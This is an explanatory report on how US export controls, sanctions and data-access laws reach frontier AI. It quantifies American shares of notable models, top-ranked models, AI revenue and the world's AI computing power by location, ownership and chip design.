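# Concentration of frontier AI labs and computing power under US legal jurisdiction

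## What it means for AI to be under US jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules for a person, company or thing and to enforce them. It is strongest on the state's own territory, but some laws, called extraterritorial, bind people, goods or data outside the country. The United States has several such laws. They matter for artificial intelligence because American companies develop most frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), design most of the chips that train and run those models, and operate many of the data centres that house the chips.

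An AI system can come under US law through the location of its servers, the company that provides it, the goods that go into it, the nationality of its users, or the Americans and American banks that handle its business. A system may fall under one of these grounds or all five, and each exposes it to different agencies and orders.

### One hospital, five grounds

Suppose a hospital in Frankfurt uses an American company's model to summarise patient records. The model runs on Nvidia chips in a data centre across the city, and a German subsidiary of an American cloud company owns the building and the servers. The patients, the doctors and the machines are all in Germany.

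Territory gives the United States the least jurisdiction in this case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls the movement of goods, software and technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all such items inside the United States, even goods that are only passing through from one foreign country to another. They do not cover the Frankfurt servers on the basis of location, but they do cover the developer's master copy of the model if it is on a server in Oregon. US law would also cover patient records that the cloud company copied to an American site for backup.

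The United States has a firmer hold over the company, because an American court or agency can give its order to the parent company, which controls the German subsidiary. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports on two closed workshops of officials, companies and academics from both sides of the Atlantic. Some participants argued that US authorities can compel a provider headquartered in the United States to comply, wherever it stores the data. Chavez (2026) writes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, that US legal process can reach any data that a US company can reach. Congress wrote that principle into law in 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The hospital could stop relying on the cloud company by moving to a German-owned data centre, but it would still rely on the American developer of the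 model.

The chips would also remain under US export law. BIS describes three ways in which goods can be subject to the EAR. First, American-made goods stay under the EAR wherever they are, however often they change hands. Second, foreign-made goods come under the EAR when controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted ones. For some products, any amount is enough. Third, under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods come under the EAR because a factory used American technology, software or equipment to produce them, even if they contain nothing American. This rule is the important one for the hospital, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. Software that anyone may obtain without restriction falls outside the EAR.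 If the hospital downloaded an openly published American model, the EAR would not cover the model but would still cover the chips running it.

Nationality matters because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the EAR treat it as an export to the colleague's country of latest citizenship or permanent residence. A similar rule applies abroad, with exceptions, when someone in Germany releases such material to a person from a third country. A doctor who types a question into a model normally receives neither source code nor controlled technology, so for years these rules affected engineers but hardly affected users. That changed for a short time in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models. The order, which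 the department later reversed, would have applied to almost everyone on the hospital's staff.

The remaining ground for US jurisdiction is the involvement of an American person or company. US sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to do business with a person or firm on a blacklist, so a listed hospital would lose its American software supplier and the American bank that clears its dollar payments. The EAR similarly require Americans to get a licence before assisting certain activities, even when no US goods are involved (BIS, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, 2024). These activities are narrow, such as work on weapons of mass destruction and some military intelligence, so the rule is unlikely to affect a hospital.

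Jurisdiction based on dealings with the United States affects banks most severely, and even a proposed measure can be enough to close one. Chavez recounts that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day, MBaer dropped its ongoing appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never made the measure final.

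### Cutting off and looking in

These holds give the US government two kinds of power. Cut-off power lets it make a supplier stop providing a product or service. Data-access power lets it make a company hand over data or assist in surveillance. Chavez calls them the kill switch and the long arm, and criticises European officials for conflating them.

The distinction between data-access power and cut-off power goes back to *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They observed that banks, internet companies and manufacturers seeking efficiency route more and more of their business through a few heavily connected hubs. These hubs aren't designed as instruments of state power, but a government with jurisdiction over one can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which corresponds to data-access power. Farrell and Newman called this the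 panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer could see everyone. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which corresponds to cut-off power and which they called the chokepoint effect.

"Weaponized Interdependence" argues that a government needs both jurisdiction over a network and domestic laws and agencies that let it order surveillance or exclusion. The United States could both monitor and exclude others from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions among some 11,000 institutions, as long as its European allies agreed. It could monitor internet communications without asking anyone, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off from the network.

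Their second finding does not apply to AI. Frontier AI depends on scarce physical chips, and export law had covered physical goods for decades, so the institution they found missing already existed. According to Chavez, the June 2026 order was the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

People disagree about how much a cut-off would matter. Some participants in the DFRLab workshops played down the danger, pointing out that global finance had survived when whole countries lost access to SWIFT. That is true, but a hospital cut off from AI services would be in the position of the excluded banks, so what happened to those banks is the more relevant comparison.

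Two agencies hold most of the cut-off power:

- BIS administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It can bar the supply of American technology by destination, by use, or by type of user.
- The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It can make it unlawful for Americans to deal with a named person or organisation.

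Data access belongs mainly to others:

- The Justice Department demands stored data for criminal investigations under the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended to data that American providers hold abroad.
- The intelligence agencies, above all the National Security Agency, use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make providers assist secretly in surveillance of foreigners outside the country. Under Executive Order 12333 they also collect data abroad with no provider's help.

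### How a licence requirement works

Most export controls take the form of a licence requirement, which prohibits an export unless officials permit it case by case. Much of what the EAR cover needs no licence. BIS warns readers not to confuse being "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS may regulate an item, with needing a licence to ship it. An exporter first looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, which numbers each controlled type of product, and then checks the destination, the user and the use. If that combination calls for a licence and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait. BIS can refuse, or approve with conditions, and under existing rules, Chavez notes, it can revoke a licence later "in whole or in part, without notice."

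For advanced AI chips, the licence requirement depends heavily on the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for three groups of countries that BIS treats as security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Germany is in none of these groups, so Nvidia can normally ship to Frankfurt without a licence. However, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence even for Frankfurt if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The hospital's supply of chips can therefore depend on the data centre's other customers.

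BIS can impose such a requirement without a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it needs a licence for particular goods, customers or destinations, even if the goods were not previously on any control list. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024) explains that the letter also states how BIS will treat applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. A company that goes ahead without the licence violates the EAR, while a rival that has received no letter can go on selling. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before its public rule of 7 October on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that article objected that such restrictions never appear on the public list and do not fall on everyone equally.

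The letters can also stop business that BIS has already approved. In May 2025 BIS sent a series of them to companies that trade with China, including makers of chip-design software. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025), a trade consultant said BIS was suspending some of its clients' existing licences, including those that let foreign employees work with controlled technology. The November 2026 rule extends this power to data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS may now impose a licence requirement by informing a party that particular items carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted kind of data centre.

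### Who has to approve

Two officials can authorise such a notice for foreign-made goods: the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade and Technology Security and the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade. They may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. Other powers require more signatures, and a few require a judge's approval.

| Power | Who decides on a single use | Role of a judge beforehand | Role of Congress |
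|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement or "is informed" letter (ECRA) | BIS officials | None | None for a single use; the statute is permanent |
| Sanctions (IEEPA) | Treasury officials, once the president has declared a national emergency | None | Can vote to end the emergency, subject to the president's veto |
| Demand for stored data (Stored Communications Act and CLOUD Act) | Federal prosecutors | In practice, issues a warrant for the contents of files and messages; a subpoena is enough for basic account details | None for a single use; the statute is permanent |
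| Surveillance with a provider's help (Section 702) | Intelligence officials, within a programme that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise | A special court approves the programme's yearly rules, but not each target | Must renew the power periodically |
| Collection abroad without a provider (Executive Order 12333) | Intelligence agencies | None | Oversight by committee |

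Officials can use either cut-off power, or collect intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333, without going to a judge first. Prosecutors normally have to persuade a court before they can make a provider hand over the hospital's files, but BIS can stop chip shipments to a data centre without court approval. A company can sue afterwards, but Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for legal challenges to federal agencies. Congress has the most control over Section 702, because that power expires unless renewed. It expired in June 2026 during a fight over renewal, though according to Chavez, collection under existing certifications continues into 2027.

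The executive branch can partly decide how far its own export powers extend. BIS used to advise that the EAR did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes, BIS apparently assumed it needed the legislation. In November 2026, BIS issued its rule on data centres although the bill had not become law. Its announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a White House body (BIS, 2026). A court may still find that ECRA does not authorise the rule, but companies have to comply until one does.

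### Why the share matters

The more of the world's AI falls under one jurisdiction, the more a single government can do with these powers, for two reasons. First, anyone it cuts off has fewer substitutes. If the hospital could switch to an equally good French model, on chips that owed nothing to American technology, an order from Washington would disrupt its work for some weeks. If no such model or chips exist, the order could leave it without frontier AI. Second, the government needs less consent from other governments. Farrell and Newman argued that when hubs lie in several jurisdictions, governments have to act together to exploit them, as the United States had to with Europe over SWIFT, and each partner can then refuse. When every hub is in one country, no foreign government has that veto. The remaining checks on the executive are domestic, and for cut-offs they mostly come after the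 fact. The president still needs a legal power that fits the case, but a larger share of the world's AI makes every such power more useful. That share differs between models, chips and data centres.

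## How many of the frontier models come from US companies

American developers made about half of the notable AI models released in 2025, but all ten of the most capable. The US share is larger when the threshold for inclusion is higher, and it also depends on whether it is measured by number of models, computing power, test scores or money.

### Counting models

The most widely quoted count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It lists 50 notable American models released in 2025, or 53 per cent of the 95 worldwide, compared with 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Press accounts that give China 31 have probably added Hong Kong.

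The survey took its list from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, as it stood on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, had more than a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop, or was historically important. A model can meet one of these criteria without being near the frontier. The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with American and Chinese authors counts once for each country.

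Three companies made most of the notable American models in 2025. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Anthropic 7. A government could restrict most of the notable American models by giving orders to only these three companies. Alibaba, the largest Chinese contributor, released 11 notable models that year.

A somewhat higher threshold changes the national shares very little. Epoch AI also counts "large-scale" models, whose training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. In data through September 2025, over half of these models were American and a quarter were Chinese, and the Chinese share had been growing. But 10²³ FLOP is no longer much, since Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took five thousand times as many.

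### Adding up training compute

Models can also be weighted by the compute used to train them. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models published each year, using Epoch's database as of 7 August 2026. When a model has developers in several countries, he divides its compute equally among them, which avoids the AI Index's double counting. On this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

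The American share of training compute depends heavily on a few very large training runs. Epoch AI's estimates for five models from 2025, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, are 500 for Grok 4, 66 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 15 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 4.4 for Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and 4.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, account for 96 per cent of the total. Without Grok 4, the American share falls to 74 per cent. Epoch labels its figures for the three largest models "speculative".

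Poleg's method also leaves out every model without a numeric estimate. In December 2025 these included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, because the leading American labs no longer disclose enough about their training to produce one. Compute shares therefore probably understate the American lead.

### The ten strongest models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. These were the ten highest-scoring models in December 2025:

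| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | 152.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 152.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 150.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 146.4 |

US companies made 53 per cent of all notable models but all of the ten strongest. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3 and just missed the top ten. Its rank is uncertain because Epoch's margin of error for the score runs from 139.8 to 153.2.

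The American share of the top ten is 100 per cent partly because the ranking counts several versions from the same company, with OpenAI alone taking five places. If we count only each developer's best model, the American companies Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI come first, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. That lowers the American share to 57 per cent of the top seven. Anyone who needs the best model still has to buy from an American company, though the three Chinese developers offer substitutes that rank close behind.

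### How far behind the Chinese models are

Stanford HAI wrote in the same 2026 survey that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because the percentage is misleading.

Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating, but this percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If every model had 1,000 more points, the same votes would give a gap of 1.6 per cent.

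Under the standard chess rating formula, a player who leads by *d* points can expect to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the games. A 39-point lead is small by this measure, since voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one 56 per cent of the time. However, votes on everyday requests may not reveal much about performance on hard tasks, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rating may partly reflect tuning to the site.

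Epoch measures the gap between the best Chinese and American models in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long ago the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. No Chinese model led at any point between 2023 and the end of 2025. Months are the more useful unit for a user who loses access to American models, because they show how much progress the user would lose.

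US companies still led in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That score is not directly comparable with earlier ones because the firm often changes the tests in the index. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, avoids the problem by using one fixed version of the firm's Progress Index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on that version on 3 December 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. On this index, Chinese developers were at most about three months behind, less than half of Epoch's earlier average.

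Not every US AI developer is at the frontier. In March 2026, Meta's best model had an Arena rating of 1,335, well below Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424.

### Revenue and use

The American lead is much larger in revenue. Epoch AI estimates, in a report of 6 October 2026 listed in its *Leading AI companies*, that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by the journalist 张, lists about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

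These figures are annualised, which means they project recent sales over a whole year. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) notes that the research firm Rhodium Group arrived at similar numbers in September but warned that the measure has limitations. The comparison omits Google, and for ByteDance and Alibaba it mainly covers sales of model access, which are only part of their AI business.

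Revenue is a weaker measure of how much people use each country's models. Rhodium puts the cost of a task at $0.04 to $0.50 on Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, which lets other companies sell access to them. Zhipu published GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and 26 rival providers were offering it within three weeks. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

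Counting use on OpenRouter almost reverses the American lead. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the tokens companies use (the small units of text that models read and write) rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is probably not typical, because it makes switching to a cheaper model easy and large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can buy directly from those companies. Revenue is the better guide to the US government's power to cut off access, because it reflects services that an American company must keep providing and that the government could order it to stop.

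### DeepMind, Mistral and rented chips

Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch tags its Gemini models as both American and British. Counting each as half American would lower the American total among the ten strongest models from ten to nine. The AI Index lists DeepMind's work under Google in its count by organisation, and its count by country gives Britain only one notable model for 2025.

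Two states can each have jurisdiction over the whole of the same model, even though statistics have to divide it between them so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Britain can make rules for DeepMind's offices and staff in London. The United States can give orders to Google, which controls DeepMind and sells Gemini, and an order to stop supplying a customer would apply to the entire model, whoever built it. US export law is more limited, however. The EAR cover any copy on an American server, but they would cover a model that DeepMind developed and kept in London only through American content or technology. For most of the powers in question, counting Gemini as wholly American is still more accurate than counting it as half American.

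Mistral, a French developer, is the only European company in Stanford HAI's comparison of leading Arena providers. Its best model scored 1,416 points in March 2026, 87 behind Claude Opus 4.6. By the Elo formula used in chess, voters would prefer Claude 62 per cent of the time. Every tally counts Mistral's models as French. Because the company has no American parent, the US government would have to act through its suppliers, such as the makers of its chips.

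If a lab based in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model, the model counts as Chinese because Epoch assigns international developers to the country of their headquarters. The training still depends on hardware that falls under US export law. BIS could use the November 2026 rule on data centres to restrict the rental itself and prevent the lab's next training run, but it could not take back a finished model.

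Foreign capacity is valuable to these labs because China has received only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, against 72 per cent for the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading Chinese companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Zhipu has shown that the alternatives can work by training its 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

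### Why published weights escape the developer's jurisdiction

GLM-5 is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests to those servers. Users depend on the provider to keep running the model, so a government with jurisdiction over the provider can stop the service. A provider's commercial decisions can also end access. According to AI Central, when Anthropic retired two older Claude models, every application that used them had to switch or stop working.

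A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines with no connection to the developer. An order to the developer can stop it from publishing the next version or make it remove the file from its website, but the developer cannot disable copies that others already have. Users remain subject to the laws of their own country. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban would not apply to a hospital in Frankfurt.

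Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The average gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The software nonprofit Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka found that most open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

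The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to its performance on new work. In October 2026, Epoch put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

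Few of the strongest open-weight models are American. According to @IT's summary, the analyst firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that nearly all of the largest and most capable were Chinese, with a few exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But Chinese developers also keep some models closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max as closed, like the American flagships of the same month.

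Running a model also takes hardware that many users who download the weights may not have. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla describes uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top one, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A user without enough hardware has to use a hosting company, and Moonshot has discussed sharing revenue from its models with three American hosts, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The US government could order those companies to stop hosting Kimi K3, even though it could not recall the weights.

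## Where AI computing power sits and who owns it

Roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and American companies own slightly more than that. About 95 per cent of the world's total comes from chips that American companies designed.

Location and ownership need separate counts because they often differ. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activities in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor territory alone establishes government control.

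Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

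The unit does not account for memory, software quality or the links between chips, all of which affect how a chip performs in use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Clusters, shipments and buyers

The simplest way to estimate each country's share of AI computing power is to list the known large installations. Epoch AI keeps a database of GPU clusters, large groups of the graphics processors that do most AI work. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the database, and China had 15 per cent. Many entries involve guesswork. For a planned 700-megawatt site near Atlanta, Epoch AI assumed a particular Nvidia chip and calculated from the power supply that the site would hold 300,000 chips.

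The database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time, so including the missing clusters could change the shares considerably. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify little about China's computing infrastructure. China's actual share could still be 15 per cent or lower, since the database also missed most American capacity.

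Coverage has since improved. A newer database draws on satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In July, when it covered 27 per cent, China had three of the 60 largest sites, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

Customs records cover much more of the hardware. Epoch AI combined them with data on domestic production and found that the United States has received 72 per cent of new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of each year's new supply rose from between 60 and 63 per cent in 2022 to 2024 to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises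 the data. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

Recent deliveries make up most of these totals because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up 70 per cent of the total, and a country that received no new chips for a year would fall to less than a third of its earlier share. Sales growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but even at that pace the country's share would fall to 40 per cent of its earlier level. A government that controls only new shipments can therefore weaken another country's position within a year or two.

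Customs figures depend on honest declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds the gap consistent with smuggling. These servers at least appeared in China's records, but if smugglers deceive both customs offices, a count based on customs records can assign the chips to the wrong country.

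Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have sold, mainly from the sellers' revenue, and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

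Ownership figures include some chips that are not yet running. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch's method also simplifies joint ventures by crediting a data centre to a technology company even when outside investors own part of it. The figures do not show where the chips are, and American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

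### Why China's share comes out at 5, 10 or 15 per cent

Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the 5 per cent in the ownership data and the 10 per cent in the customs data. The ownership data leave smuggled chips out of China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

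Without smuggled chips, China has just over 5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips brings its total to about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. The world total stays the same because those chips were already counted as sales to other buyers. China's share would be 7 per cent with the low estimate of smuggling and 14 per cent with the high estimate.

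The smuggling estimate is based on two calculations. In the first, the researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been smuggled, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost half came from a single case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The researchers then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

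The medians were about 530,000 for diverted chips and 700,000 for resold ones. These agree reasonably well, but the first depends heavily on an assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. The researchers based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst who extended an earlier estimate for 2024, put the total at 452,000.

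Huawei's limited output helps to explain why China's share is so low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The 5 and 10 per cent figures both include Huawei's chips, so those chips do not explain the difference between them.

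Huawei also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. About a third of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

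The 15 per cent figure is the least reliable, because it is a share of known clusters and the database contained few of the world's chips. It is also the oldest, dating from May 2025. China's share of ownership has been falling, so part of the difference between the figures may be real change since then.

All three figures leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include it by counting every chip that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk was confident in its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

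Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million in October 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. The rented share is uncertain. ChinaTalk first estimated it at more than a third of China's computing power, but by November had cut that to about a fifth, according to its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

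### How much falls under US jurisdiction

These estimates make it possible to work out how much of the world's AI computing power the United States can reach on each ground.

Customs data indicate that 72 per cent of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, so a fair comparison requires an estimate of the US share by location at that date. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was new that year. If 72 per cent of the new chips and about 62 per cent of the older ones went to the United States, the US share at the end of 2025 was about 69 per cent.

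The five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centres, which adds nearly 3 points. The resulting 74 per cent is an underestimate because it leaves out other American cloud companies such as CoreWeave. American companies appear to own somewhat more computing power than the United States contains, which would make sense if they build more abroad than foreign companies build in America. But the 5-point difference is well within the error of the two methods.

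The American share is much higher when measured by who designed the chips. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google's own chips came to almost 4 million. Those two companies designed about 85 per cent of the world's total, and two other American companies, Amazon and AMD, designed most of the rest. Huawei is the only foreign designer in the ownership data, which assign its chips to Chinese customers. Those customers own just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power, including the Nvidia and AMD chips they bought legally, so Huawei's share must be smaller. American designs therefore make up about 95 per cent, or slightly less counting smaller foreign designers.

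| Ground for US jurisdiction | Share at the end of 2025 | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the United States | About 69% | All those on US territory, whoever owns them |
| Ownership by an American company | At least 74% | Those of the five hyperscalers and xAI, in any country |
| Design by an American company | About 95% | Those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, whoever owns them |

The three shares add up to 238 per cent because many chips count more than once. An Nvidia chip in a Microsoft data centre in Texas, for example, counts in every row. If 69 per cent of computing power is in the United States and American companies own 74 per cent, at least 43 per cent must be both, because the two shares add up to 143 per cent. By the same reasoning, at least 38 per cent must come from chips that American companies designed and own and that are in the United States. The true overlap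 is probably much larger, but the data do not link each chip's owner to its location.

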